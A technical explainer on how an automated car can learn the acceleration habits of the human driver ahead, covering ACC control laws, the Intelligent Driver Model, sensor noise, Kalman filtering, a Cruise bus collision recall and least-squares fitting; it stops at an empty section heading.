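# Learning the acceleration pattern of the human driver ahead for automated car-following

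## What following a human driver involves

In automated car-following, a vehicle controls its own speed behind another vehicle in the same lane. The vehicle in front, which here always has a human driver, is the leader, and the automated vehicle behind it is the follower. Many cars on sale already do a simple form of this with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed on an open road and slows to keep a chosen distance behind slower traffic. A more advanced follower would also estimate how the particular driver ahead tends to speed up and brake, and adjust its own distance and acceleration to suit. The leader's acceleration pattern is a summary of those habits.

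Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps the same distance behind a driver who brakes often as behind one who rarely brakes. For example, an automated car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway might spend ten minutes behind a driver who brakes every half minute or so, often at 3 m/s², and then speeds up again. After that driver exits, the car might follow one who brakes lightly once in ten minutes and otherwise just lifts off the accelerator.

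The follower could respond better to each driver if it could estimate which one is ahead. It could hold 60 m instead of 45 m behind the frequent braker, so the extra space absorbs much of each slowdown, and avoid accelerating into space that the leader will probably take away again. Behind the steady driver, 45 m is comfortable, and a longer gap mostly wastes road. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamical Modeling Framework for Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control*, note that commercial ACC cars tend to keep longer time gaps than human drivers do, which reduces the number of vehicles a road can carry.

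A driver who has driven steadily for ten minutes will probably do so for the eleventh, but may still brake as hard as the car allows if a deer runs out. The ten minutes are poor evidence about such a stop, so showing that a 45 m gap is comfortable does not yet show that it is safe.

### Gap, closing speed and time gap

The gap $s$ is the distance in metres from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. The closing speed $\Delta v$ is the follower's speed minus the leader's, $v_F - v_L$, and is positive when the follower is catching up. Much of the ACC literature uses the opposite sign. The time gap is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so a gap of 45 m at 30 m/s is a time gap of 1.5 s.

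Two equations connect these quantities to the accelerations of the two vehicles, $a_F$ and $a_L$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\Delta v, \qquad \frac{d\Delta v}{dt} = a_F - a_L$$

The accelerations therefore act on the gap at one remove. They change the closing speed, and the closing speed changes the gap. If both accelerations stay constant for a time $t$, the gap becomes

$$s(t) = s(0) - \Delta v(0)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_L - a_F)\,t^2$$

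Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, then holds 24 m/s. A follower that does nothing in those two seconds loses only 6 m of gap, but is then closing at 6 m/s. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs three more seconds to match the leader's speed and loses another 9 m, for a total of 15 m. If it had started the same braking one second earlier, it would have lost 9 m in total. Much of the value of knowing how the leader drives comes from that second, because the follower can either react sooner or leave enough gap in advance that reacting late does not matter.

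### How ordinary ACC computes its acceleration

Most ACC systems aim for a constant time gap, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), which cites a range of 0.8 to 2.2 s from the international standard ISO 15622. At 30 m/s that is anything from 24 to 66 m. The usual control law adds two corrections:

$$a_F = k_1\,(s - \eta - \tau v_F) + k_2\,(v_L - v_F)$$

The first bracket is the gap error, the actual gap minus the desired one. The desired gap is a standstill distance $\eta$ plus the follower's speed multiplied by a set time gap $\tau$. The second bracket is the leader's speed minus the follower's. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to each. They must make the controlled system stable, so that a disturbance to the gap dies away, as *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Parameter Identification of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023)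 explains for a version without the standstill distance.

Shang and Wang use values fitted to field data from a real ACC car: $k_1 = 0.053$ s⁻², $k_2 = 0.293$ s⁻¹, $\tau = 0.937$ s and $\eta = 10.8$ m. At 30 m/s the desired gap is then 38.9 m. (Because of the standstill distance, this is a true time gap of 1.3 s and not 0.937 s.) Let the follower sit at exactly that gap when the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s². At that first instant both brackets are zero and the law commands no braking at all. One second later, if the follower is still at 30 m/s, the gap is 1.5 m too short and the closing speed is 3 m/s, so the command is

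$$0.053 \times (-1.5) + 0.293 \times (-3) \approx -0.96 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is about a third of the leader's braking. Nearly all of it comes from the closing speed. Designers also limit the output for comfort. In the classic version that Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Car-Following Models*, review, the acceleration must lie between −3 and 2 m/s². If the leader brakes harder than that, the gap has to make up the difference until an emergency system or the occupant steps in.

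Real cars respond even later. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 models with ACC engaged behind a lead car that ran through preset speed changes. They fitted the law above to each car, adding a delay in sensing the gap and the leader's speed. The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 s. They tested every car at its shortest and longest distance settings, and the setting affected $k_1$ and $k_2$ as well as the time gap. In one full-size sedan, the time gap rose from 0.82 to 2.05 s from the shortest to the longest setting, while $k_1$ fell from 0.052 to 0.012 and $k_2$ halved, so the car responded more weakly.

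The occupant's distance button thus changes how the car follows. The equation uses only the leader's present distance and speed, so two leaders that match on both produce the same command, even if one of them has braked twenty times in the past ten minutes. Real systems may behave differently, because the formula is an approximation made from outside. Shang and Wang describe commercial ACC systems as proprietary black boxes whose logic researchers can only infer from driving data. The fits by Gunter and colleagues were generally worst in sudden slowdowns, where the error in the simulated gap reached 9.5 m for one hybrid car.

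### A formula for the human driver

To describe a leader's habits, the follower needs some formula with room for them. A driver model gives a driver's acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed, with adjustable parameters that differ from one driver to another. A widely used one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways:

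$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s_{\text{des}}}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s_{\text{des}} = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

When the driver being studied is the leader, $v$ is the leader's speed, and $s$ and $\Delta v$ are the leader's gap and closing speed to whatever is ahead of it. The formula does not include the follower.

| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value |
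|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
| $T$ | Preferred time gap | 1.6 s |
| $s_0$ | Gap kept when standing still | 2 m |
| $a$ | Acceleration from rest on an empty road | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | How sharply acceleration tails off near $v_0$ | 4 |

The values come from Treiber and colleagues. *Gaussian Process-Based Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the same set, including the 2 m standstill gap. The first five parameters are the main ones, and modellers usually leave $\delta$ at 4.

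Inside the square brackets, the 1 and the speed term describe a driver alone on the road, who accelerates at $a$ from rest and more gently as the speed approaches $v_0$. The last term represents braking and depends on the desired gap $s_{\text{des}}$ relative to the actual gap. Because of the square, it grows quickly as the actual gap shrinks. The desired gap lengthens when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead, but less so for a driver with a large $b$, who is content to brake late.

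Now put a leader with these typical values at 30 m/s, 70 m behind a lorry doing 28 m/s. The speed term is $(30/33.3)^4 = 0.656$. The desired gap is $2 + 48 + 27.2 = 77.2$ m, where the 27.2 m is the allowance for closing at 2 m/s. The braking term is $(77.2/70)^2 = 1.215$. The acceleration is therefore

$$0.73 \times (1 - 0.656 - 1.215) \approx -0.64 \text{ m/s}^2$$

A different driver, with $T = 1.0$ s and $b = 3$ m/s², would want a gap of only 52.3 m in the same position and would slow at just 0.16 m/s². This driver keeps closing in and has to brake harder later. Treiber and colleagues interpret a high $b$ as less anticipation, which is one plausible description of the driver who brakes sharply on the motorway.

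The parameters can differ from the quantities their names suggest. At 30 m/s the typical driver is already close to the desired speed and has little urge to accelerate, so the model settles at a steady gap of about 85 m, or 2.8 s, although $T$ is 1.6 s. A follower that estimated $T$ directly from the observed gap would make it much too large at this speed.

The parameters $a$ and $b$ describe everyday driving rather than the limits of the car. With $a$ = 0.73 m/s², reaching 100 km/h from rest takes 45 s, although Treiber and colleagues point out that an average car can do it in 10 to 20 s. The model can also brake harder than the comfortable deceleration $b$. If a driver at 30 m/s meets a stationary obstacle 150 m ahead, steady braking at 3 m/s² would just avoid it, but the braking term is roughly 5.4 m/s² for a driver whose $b$ is 1.67 m/s². Treiber and colleagues intended this overreaction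 to represent how a driver brings an emergency back under control.

### Three things to learn about the leader

The leader's current acceleration, its usual acceleration pattern and the limits of its acceleration are three separate things to estimate, and a follower can know one well while knowing almost nothing about another.

The leader's current acceleration is measured, though the measurement is noisy when the follower has to work it out from changes in speed, and it is out of date within a second or so. Using it removes the lag in the ACC law, which responds only after a closing speed has built up. Zhang and colleagues give a law for cooperative ACC, in which cars exchange data by radio, that adds a term equal to the leader's current acceleration multiplied by a gain. The follower then starts to brake as soon as the leader does.

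Learning the leader's usual pattern takes longer, since the follower has to watch the leader speed up and slow down several times before it can fit IDM parameters or count how often the leader brakes. The follower can then use the pattern to plan ahead, when deciding what gap to hold for the next few minutes or whether to accelerate into a space that has just opened.

The leader's maximum braking depends on its brakes and tyres, the road surface and how hard the driver is willing to press the pedal. In Zhang and colleagues' cooperative system, the leader transmits its braking capability and the follower uses this to calculate a safe distance. An ordinary human-driven car doesn't transmit this information, so the designer must choose a worst-case braking assumption, which is the hardest leader braking that the follower's gap is designed to handle.

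If the two drivers on the motorway were in identical cars on the same dry road, both holding a steady 30 m/s, their present accelerations would both be zero and their cars could brake equally hard. The drivers would differ only in their pattern of acceleration, which ten minutes of watching can reveal.

### Learning the leader and learning the occupant

Much research on "personalised" ACC concerns the person in the automated car rather than the driver ahead. Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* that manufacturers typically calibrate ACC for an average driver. Occupants who find it too timid or too abrupt override it with the pedals.

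Wang and colleagues, for example, recorded how a person drove behind other cars. They then trained a Gaussian process, a statistical method for learning a curve or surface from examples, to reproduce that person's acceleration from the gap, the car's own speed and the leader's speed. A minute of driving, sampled ten times a second, was enough to train a reasonable model. In a driving simulator, people overrode the personalised system for 60% less time on average than one widely used ACC model and 85% less than another.

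This system takes the leader's speed as an input but learns how its occupant likes to drive, so it needs retraining when the occupant changes but not when the leader does. Wang and colleagues also added a safety filter, which adjusts the commanded acceleration where necessary to prevent a rear-end collision and assumes that the leader will continue at constant speed. The methods would also work for modelling the leader, since both problems involve learning a model of one person from recorded driving. However, the follower should use the two models differently. It can imitate its occupant within safe limits, but it should allow for a leader's sharp braking without necessarily copying it.

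Carmakers have put cruise control that learns from the car's own driver into their products. Kia's owner's manual page *Based on driving style* describes a system that learns the driver's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed, but only while that person is driving. Hyundai announced a similar machine-learning cruise control that distinguishes more than 10,000 driving patterns. Its engineers programmed it to avoid learning unsafe ones.

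Honda (2015) introduced a cruise control that predicts whether a car in a neighbouring lane is about to cut in. The prediction is based on research into typical European driving styles, so it reflects drivers in general. For ordinary following, Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow* describes a system that keeps a pre-set distance. None of these Kia, Hyundai and Honda documents describes a production system that learns the acceleration pattern of the individual driver ahead.

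## Measuring the acceleration of the vehicle ahead

To learn how a leader drives, a follower needs a record of the leader's acceleration, which its sensors do not measure directly. Several times a second, they measure the distance to the leader, and radar also measures its relative speed. The follower must estimate the acceleration from changes in these readings, which amplifies small sensor errors.

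### What radar, cameras and lidar measure

A radar unit sends out radio waves and times the echo to get the distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. The leader's acceleration then follows from the equations of motion in the previous section:

$$a_L = a_F - \frac{d\Delta v}{dt}$$

The follower measures $a_F$ with its own instruments, so the hard part is measuring the last term, the rate at which the closing speed changes. In *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units*, Wang, Gunter and colleagues (2019) checked the factory radar of a 2019 SUV against GPS receivers in both cars during 15 minutes on a Nashville freeway. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.70 m for the gap and 0.20 m/s for the relative speed. Some of that scatter comes from the GPS, so the radar's random error may be smaller.

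A camera records only an image, so software has to infer distance from the apparent size of an object whose real size is known. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) uses licence plates because their lettering has standard dimensions. Accuracy falls quickly with distance. If a car 1.8 m wide spans 40 pixels at 45 m, an error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 1.1 m. Cameras are better at recognising the type of vehicle ahead and its lane than at measuring its distance.

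Lidar times reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of points that shows the leader's position and shape, but most units do not measure speed. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) groups the points into clusters, keeps the vehicle-sized ones and follows the leader using only its position.

Many systems combine sensors for this reason. In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026), radar measures the line-of-sight speed of objects that the cameras have found. The roadside system in *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020) similarly uses camera detections to update only a vehicle's position, and radar detections to update both its position and speed. Radar can still lose the leader on bends and steep hills (*Integrating Inter-vehicular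 Communication, Vehicle Localization, and a Digital Map*, 2019).

### Brake lights and radio messages

Brake lights come on when the driver presses the brake pedal, often before the speed has changed enough to stand out in the radar readings. *V-CAS* (2024), a camera-based collision-avoidance system, uses them as an extra check at night and in bad weather, when its software may fail to detect the vehicle ahead. If the brake lights of a close car ahead are lit, the system can skip the speed estimate and brake at once. Training software to recognise brake lights takes many labelled images, and *TLD* (2024) describes its dataset as the first large-scale one for this task.

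An ordinary brake lamp is either on or off, so it looks the same at a deceleration of 1 m/s² as at 8 m/s². It is more useful for timing the start and end of braking than for measuring its strength, and it usually does not light when the driver slows by lifting off the accelerator. *Incandescent Bulb and LED Brake Lights* (2020) describes an experimental centre lamp whose brightness varied with deceleration, which helped following drivers judge the deceleration more accurately.

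The vehicle ahead could transmit its acceleration by radio. In cooperative ACC, the leader usually sends its desired acceleration, according to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control With Adaptive Kalman Filter* (2019). Its controller has just calculated this value, so the follower receives it before the leader has fully responded. A human driver calculates no such value, so a connected car driven by a human could at best send its measured acceleration and pedal positions, and only if both cars have compatible radios.

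The links also suffer transient outages, which Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues (2025) call inevitable in *Toward Resilient CACC Systems for Automated Vehicles*. A transmitted GPS position does not replace radar either. In the platooning experiments of *Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning* (2020), distances measured by radar had smaller errors than those calculated from GPS. The follower therefore has to rely on its own sensors for most human leaders.

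### Noise and lag

Suppose that the follower gets a reading of the leader's speed ten times a second, each with an independent random error of 0.1 m/s. The simplest estimate of acceleration is the difference between two successive readings divided by 0.1 s. Both readings contribute an error, so the error in the estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.1}{0.1} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

About a third of the time, a leader at perfectly constant speed would seem to be braking or accelerating harder than that.

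Fitting a straight line through the last second of readings works much better. The slope of the line is the acceleration, and with eleven readings at times $t_i$ its error is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar{t}\,)^2}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1.1}} \approx 0.1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

However, the slope describes the whole second, so on average it is half a second out of date. When the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s², the measured deceleration is only 1.5 m/s² half a second later and reaches 3 m/s² after a full second.

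If the follower simply copies the estimated acceleration, the gap shrinks by the leader's drop in speed multiplied by the lag. The table applies this to two cars that start at 30 m/s.

| Readings used | Random error | Average lag | Gap lost when the leader slows to 24 m/s | Gap lost when the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (simple difference) | 1.4 m/s² | 0.05 s | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| 6 (half a second) | 0.24 m/s² | 0.25 s | 1.5 m | 7.5 m |
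| 11 (one second) | 0.10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 3 m | 15 m |
| 21 (two seconds) | 0.04 m/s² | 1 s | 6 m | 30 m |

Losing 3 m hardly matters when the driver ahead slows a little on a motorway, but in a full stop the same half-second delay takes up 15 m, a third of a 45 m gap. A real controller would recover some of that distance by also responding to the gap and closing speed, but the delay in the brakes would add to the loss.

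The driving system in *InterFuserDVS* (2026) smooths its speed estimates because, with less smoothing, noise could trigger emergency braking for no reason. It gives each new reading a weight of 0.4 multiplied by the confidence of the detection, and gives the previous smoothed value the rest. The estimate therefore lags more when the system sees the leader poorly, by an average of 4 frames at half confidence compared with 1.5 at full confidence.

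The noise problem is far worse when a sensor measures only position, because the software has to take differences twice. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, give the resulting errors for readings a time $dt$ apart, where $\sigma_x$ is the random error in position:

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{2}\,dt}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{dt^2}$$

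When a vehicle's position is recorded ten times a second, a position error of 10 cm produces errors of 0.7 m/s in speed and 24 m/s² in acceleration. These figures come from work on vehicle tracks recorded by cameras on tall buildings above Californian motorways. In one dataset, two thirds of the accelerations were beyond ±3 m/s², and drivers seemed to switch between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second.

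To repair the tracks, Thiemann and colleagues averaged each value with its neighbours before and after it, giving nearer ones more weight, with a smoothing width of 1 s for speed and 4 s for acceleration. A follower cannot do this live because it has no future readings, but it can smooth a stored record without lag. Even then, a large width can make sharp braking look gentle. If a leader brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, smoothing with the 4 s width reduces the peak to about 0.7 m/s².

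### A Kalman filter for the leader's motion

The usual compromise is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the leader's position $p$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$, and of the uncertainty in each. The filter goes through two steps each time a reading arrives.

**Prediction.** The filter moves the last estimate forward by one time step $dt$, assuming that the acceleration has stayed the same:

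$$p^- = p + v\,dt + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,dt^2, \qquad v^- = v + a\,dt, \qquad a^- = a$$

The minus sign marks a value from before the new reading. The uncertainty grows in this step because the leader may have pressed or released a pedal since the last reading. In matrix form, $P^- = APA^T + Q$, where $P$ holds the uncertainties, $A$ contains the equations of motion and $Q$ allows for changes that the equations leave out.

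**Correction.** The filter compares the prediction with the new reading $y$ and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$x = x^- + K\,(y - Cx^-), \qquad K = P^-C^T\left(CP^-C^T + R\right)^{-1}$$

Here $x$ contains the three estimates, $C$ picks out the quantities the sensor measures, and $R$ describes the sensor's random error. The gain $K$ is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. The uncertainty then shrinks to $(I - KC)P^-$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the cycle repeats. The filter can correct the acceleration even though no sensor measures it, because a leader that is slower than predicted has probably been braking.

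The designer's main decision is how much change in acceleration to allow for in $Q$. With the same speed readings as before, a typical change of 0.1 m/s² per step, and position left out to keep the sums short, the gains settle at 0.36 for speed and 0.8 s⁻¹ for acceleration. If the leader is driving at a steady 30 m/s and starts to brake at 3 m/s², the reading a tenth of a second later, ignoring noise, is 29.7 m/s, 0.3 m/s below the prediction. The filter lowers its speed estimate by 0.11 m/s and its acceleration estimate to −0.24 m/s². The next reading is 29.4 m/s against a prediction of 29.87 m/s, and the acceleration estimate falls to −0.61 m/s².

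If the designer allows a change of 1 m/s² per step instead, the gains rise to 0.75 and 5 s⁻¹. The estimate then reaches −1.5 m/s² after the first reading. The table compares the estimated braking at several times after the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s².

| Method | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | Random error behind a steady leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line over one second | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.10 m/s² |
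| Filter allowing 0.1 m/s² per step | 0.24 | 1.04 | 1.88 | 3.00 | 0.11 m/s² |
| Filter allowing 1 m/s² per step | 1.50 | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.58 m/s² |

With the smaller allowance, the filter responds slightly faster than the straight-line fit, with about the same noise. The larger allowance makes it much faster, but the estimate then wanders by more than half a metre per second squared even when the driver ahead is holding a steady speed. Brake lights could help, since the follower could use the larger allowance only while they are lit.

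A more realistic model lets acceleration die away, because drivers do not brake or accelerate indefinitely. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) describes the Singer model, whose two settings are the variance of the acceleration and the time over which it fades. With a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and a time constant of 2 s, the prediction step shrinks the acceleration by 5% every tenth of a second and allows a random change of about 0.31 m/s². Fixed settings have to suit both calm driving and sudden braking. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control With Adaptive Kalman Filter* estimates the leader's acceleration during radio outages with a filter that adapts as it runs. In vehicle simulations and tests with mobile robots, this filter performed better than both a filter based on the Singer model and falling back to ordinary ACC.

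The prediction can also include information about what the leader is likely to do. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) includes the control input of the vehicle ahead in its prediction step, but a human driver does not transmit this input. The racing system mentioned earlier uses a speed profile of the track, so its filter predicts braking before a corner. Such information reduces lag if it is accurate but otherwise biases the estimate. Thiemann and colleagues decided against a Kalman filter partly because it would have built assumptions about traffic into their data.

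### Building a record of one driver

To learn how the driver ahead accelerates, the following car needs good acceleration estimates, and it must first link them to that one driver and to what was happening at the time of each estimate.

Wang, Xi and Zhao (2018), in *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios*, give practical rules for selecting car-following data. Their recordings came from everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, in cars that logged the driver's pedal use and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A stretch of car-following ended if another vehicle merged into the gap, the driver signalled, the gap left the range of 10 to 120 m or the speed fell below 5 m/s. They discarded stretches of 50 s or less and roads with a bend of less than 1 km radius, where the radar might lose the vehicle ahead.

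Those rules left 49 drivers with about 36 hours of car-following each. The drivers had a foot on the brake for 4.5% of that time on average, ranging from 1.4% to 12.3%. A follower has far less data on its leader. At those rates, ten minutes behind one leader would include 27 s of braking for an average driver, 9 s for the one who braked least and 74 s for the one who braked most.

The follower would also have to adapt the rules, since it is observing the driver ahead. Ending the record at 5 m/s or 10 m cuts off the last part of a stop, which may include some of the hardest braking. It would be better to keep those moments and label them as stop-and-go traffic.

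Much of a leader's braking is a response to the vehicle in front of it. A driver who brakes twelve times in a queue may hardly brake on an open road. The follower therefore needs to record the leader's gap and closing speed to the next vehicle whenever it can see past the leader. It will also need these measurements to fit IDM parameters. If the next vehicle is more than 120 m ahead of the leader, the limit that Wang and colleagues use for car-following, the follower can label the stretch as free driving. It should label the stretch as unknown when something such as a van blocks the view.

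The follower can then mark braking events from the estimated acceleration. One workable rule would start an event when the estimate stays below −1 m/s² for half a second and end it when the estimate rises above −0.5 m/s². With a random error of 0.1 m/s², noise alone would almost never trigger an event. For each event, the follower can store the starting speed, the duration and the strongest braking. It can also store whether the brake lights were on, which helps to separate braking from coasting.

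The record should also include slope, speed and road type. On a 4% uphill gradient, gravity slows a car by about 0.39 m/s² if the driver keeps the accelerator pedal where it is. A follower that ignores the slope could mistake this for a habit of easing off. The slope can also cause an error in the follower's accelerometer reading, which includes part of gravity along with the car's own acceleration. Speed matters because cars can't accelerate as hard at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s. Road type matters because frequent braking near traffic lights is weak evidence of how the same driver will behave on a motorway.

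### Switched targets, cut-ins and a misjudged bus

The largest errors come from measuring the wrong vehicle, and software has to calculate which vehicle is the leader. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes how Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, chooses the leader. The default software first checks whether its own car is moving slowly and close to any vehicle ahead. If not, it looks for a radar target that matches a vehicle in the camera image.

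If the radar switches on a bend from the leader to a lorry in the next lane that is 5 m closer and 2 m/s slower, the Kalman filter with the smaller allowance would show the leader braking at almost 2.9 m/s² within 0.4 s. The follower might slow unnecessarily, and the record would include a false braking event.

The gap is a safer test than speed for deciding whether to reject a reading. In this filter, measured speed typically differs from the prediction by 0.125 m/s, and the switch to the lorry causes a jump of 2 m/s, 16 times as large. A limit of five times the typical difference would reject that jump, but it would also reject the first reading after a leader brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency, which differs from the prediction by 0.8 m/s, more than six times the typical value. A tenth of a second of emergency braking shortens the gap by only 4 cm more than predicted, while the switch to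 the lorry shortens it by 5 m.

A cut-in also makes the measured gap jump, but here the closer vehicle really is in the lane. The follower has to respond immediately and start a new record, or it will combine two drivers' habits into one pattern. The licence-plate system checks in every frame whether it is still tracking the same vehicle, and restarts its filter after a cut-in or when the tracked vehicle changes lanes.

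Long vehicles cause problems even when the follower has picked the right target, because their parts can move differently or disappear from view. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a pivot. Cruise, owned by General Motors, described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

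The car's software initially detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus began to slow. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it, so the car started to brake too late. The car was travelling at about ten miles per hour (4.5 m/s), and Autoblog (2023) reported moderate damage to its front and no injuries.

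The rear of the bus, which the car was about to hit, was in plain view, but the software gave more weight to a prediction about something hidden than to the rear's motion. According to the recall report, a software release on 12 January introduced the fault, which affected 300 vehicles. Cruise installed a corrected version on all of them by 25 March, two days after the collision, and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

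## Fitting a driver model to the leader

Once the follower has a clean record of the leader's acceleration, it can assume a driver model, such as the IDM or the linear law that describes ordinary ACC, and adjust the parameters until the model's accelerations match the leader's. The fitted parameters describe the leader's acceleration pattern. The follower can use them to predict, for example, how hard the leader will brake if a lorry further ahead slows by 2 m/s.

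### What the leader is reacting to

Fitting a driver model to the leader requires the leader's gap and closing speed to the next vehicle, but the leader often blocks the follower's sensors from detecting that vehicle. Methods for fitting driver models usually assume that these measurements are available. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026), for example, treats the path of the vehicle in front of the modelled driver as a known input.

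A wrong guess about the hidden vehicle gives wrong parameters. Suppose a leader with the typical IDM values is driving at a steady 25 m/s behind a lorry that the follower cannot see. If the follower assumes an open road, it will estimate the driver's desired speed as 25 m/s instead of the true 33.3 m/s. When the lorry turns off, the fitted model predicts a constant speed, but the leader accelerates at about 0.5 m/s².

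The leader may also be responding to something other than a vehicle. Mahbub, Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Safety-Aware and Data-Driven Predictive Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, treat a red light as a stationary vehicle. If the road is empty, they assume a vehicle at the limit of the look-ahead distance, travelling at the modelled driver's speed. Their follower gets the position and speed of every human-driven vehicle ahead from radio messages and roadside units, and they assume this data has no delays or errors.

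Without such messages, the follower has to rely on glimpses of the vehicle ahead of the leader, either on bends or over the leader's roof if the leader is a low car. When it cannot see that vehicle, it should stop updating the driver model. It can still record the leader's accelerations and count how often each occurs without knowing what caused them.

Fitting a model to the driver behind is easier, because that driver is reacting to the automated car itself. Schmied, Obereigner and Waschl (2017), in *Analysis and Adaptive Estimation of Human Car Following Behavior*, drove a test car with front and rear radar through city traffic and estimated how driver-model parameters vary between drivers. Such data cannot describe a particular leader, but they provide reasonable starting values for fitting a model to one.

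### Recursive least squares

The simplest model to fit is the linear law from the first section. Let $v$ be the leader's speed, $s$ its gap to the next vehicle and $u$ the next vehicle's speed. Leaving out the standstill distance, the leader's speed one time step $dt$ later is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \left[k_1(s - \tau v) + k_2(u - v)\right]dt$$

Collecting the terms in $v$, $s$ and $u$ turns this into an ordinary regression:

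$$v_{\text{new}} = \gamma_1 v + \gamma_2 s + \gamma_3 u$$

with $\gamma_1 = 1 - (k_1\tau + k_2)\,dt$, $\gamma_2 = k_1\,dt$ and $\gamma_3 = k_2\,dt$. Once the follower has estimated the three coefficients, it can recover the gains and the time gap:

$$k_1 = \frac{\gamma_2}{dt}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{\gamma_3}{dt}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1 - \gamma_1 - \gamma_3}{\gamma_2}$$

For a driver with $k_1 = 0.08$ s⁻², $k_2 = 0.12$ s⁻¹ and $\tau = 1.5$ s, and ten readings a second, the coefficients are 0.976, 0.008 and 0.012. The time gap is the ratio of two small numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in the coefficients. If the estimate of $\gamma_1$ is 0.975 instead of 0.976, the estimated time gap is 1.625 s.

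Recursive least squares updates the coefficients with each new reading, without storing the old ones. It keeps the current estimates $\hat\gamma$ and a matrix $P$ that describes their uncertainty. With $\phi = (v, s, u)^T$, each update is

$$L = \frac{P\phi}{\lambda + \phi^T P \phi}, \qquad \hat\gamma \leftarrow \hat\gamma + L\,(v_{\text{new}} - \hat\gamma^T\phi), \qquad P \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P - L\phi^T P\right)$$

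The bracketed term in the middle equation is the prediction error, and $L$ determines how much that error changes each coefficient. The forgetting factor $\lambda$ controls how quickly old readings lose weight. With $\lambda = 1$, all readings count equally.

Mahbub and colleagues start with coefficients of 0.67, 0.1 and 0.18, and with 0.01 on the diagonal of $P$. Suppose the driver in the example is at 30 m/s, 45 m behind a vehicle doing 28 m/s. The driver slows at 0.24 m/s², so the next reading is 29.976 m/s, but the starting coefficients predict 29.64 m/s. One update changes the coefficients to 0.673, 0.104 and 0.182, which brings the prediction for that situation within 0.01 m/s of the reading.

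The estimated parameters are still far from their true values. The update moved the estimate of $k_1$ from 1.0 s⁻² to 1.04 s⁻², away from the true value of 0.08 s⁻². A single reading gives one equation for three unknowns, and the update makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Only readings from different situations can determine all three coefficients.

In their Nashville radar study, Wang and colleagues tested a version of least squares that processes the whole record at once. On 620 s of noise-free simulated driving, it recovered all three parameters exactly in under a hundredth of a second. They then compared it with two other methods on real data from the ACC car. The three estimates of the time gap were close, from 1.13 to 1.26 s, but those of $k_1$ ranged from 0.017 to 0.035 s⁻². All three models reproduced the car's speed with an average error of 0.24 to 0.29 m/s, so they could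 not tell from the quality of the fit which value of $k_1$ was right. The ACC car also recorded its own speed and gap, while a follower has to estimate its leader's speed and gap from behind.

Noise also causes a systematic error. A speed reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, which looks like a driver correcting the speed. In the example, the real change in speed over one step is 0.024 m/s, about a quarter of a typical reading error of 0.1 m/s. The follower should therefore smooth the readings before fitting. It should also check that the results are plausible, because least squares can produce negative gains. In *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Parameter Identification of Adaptive Cruise Control*, one least-squares fit gave a gain of −0.11.

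### Forgetting old readings

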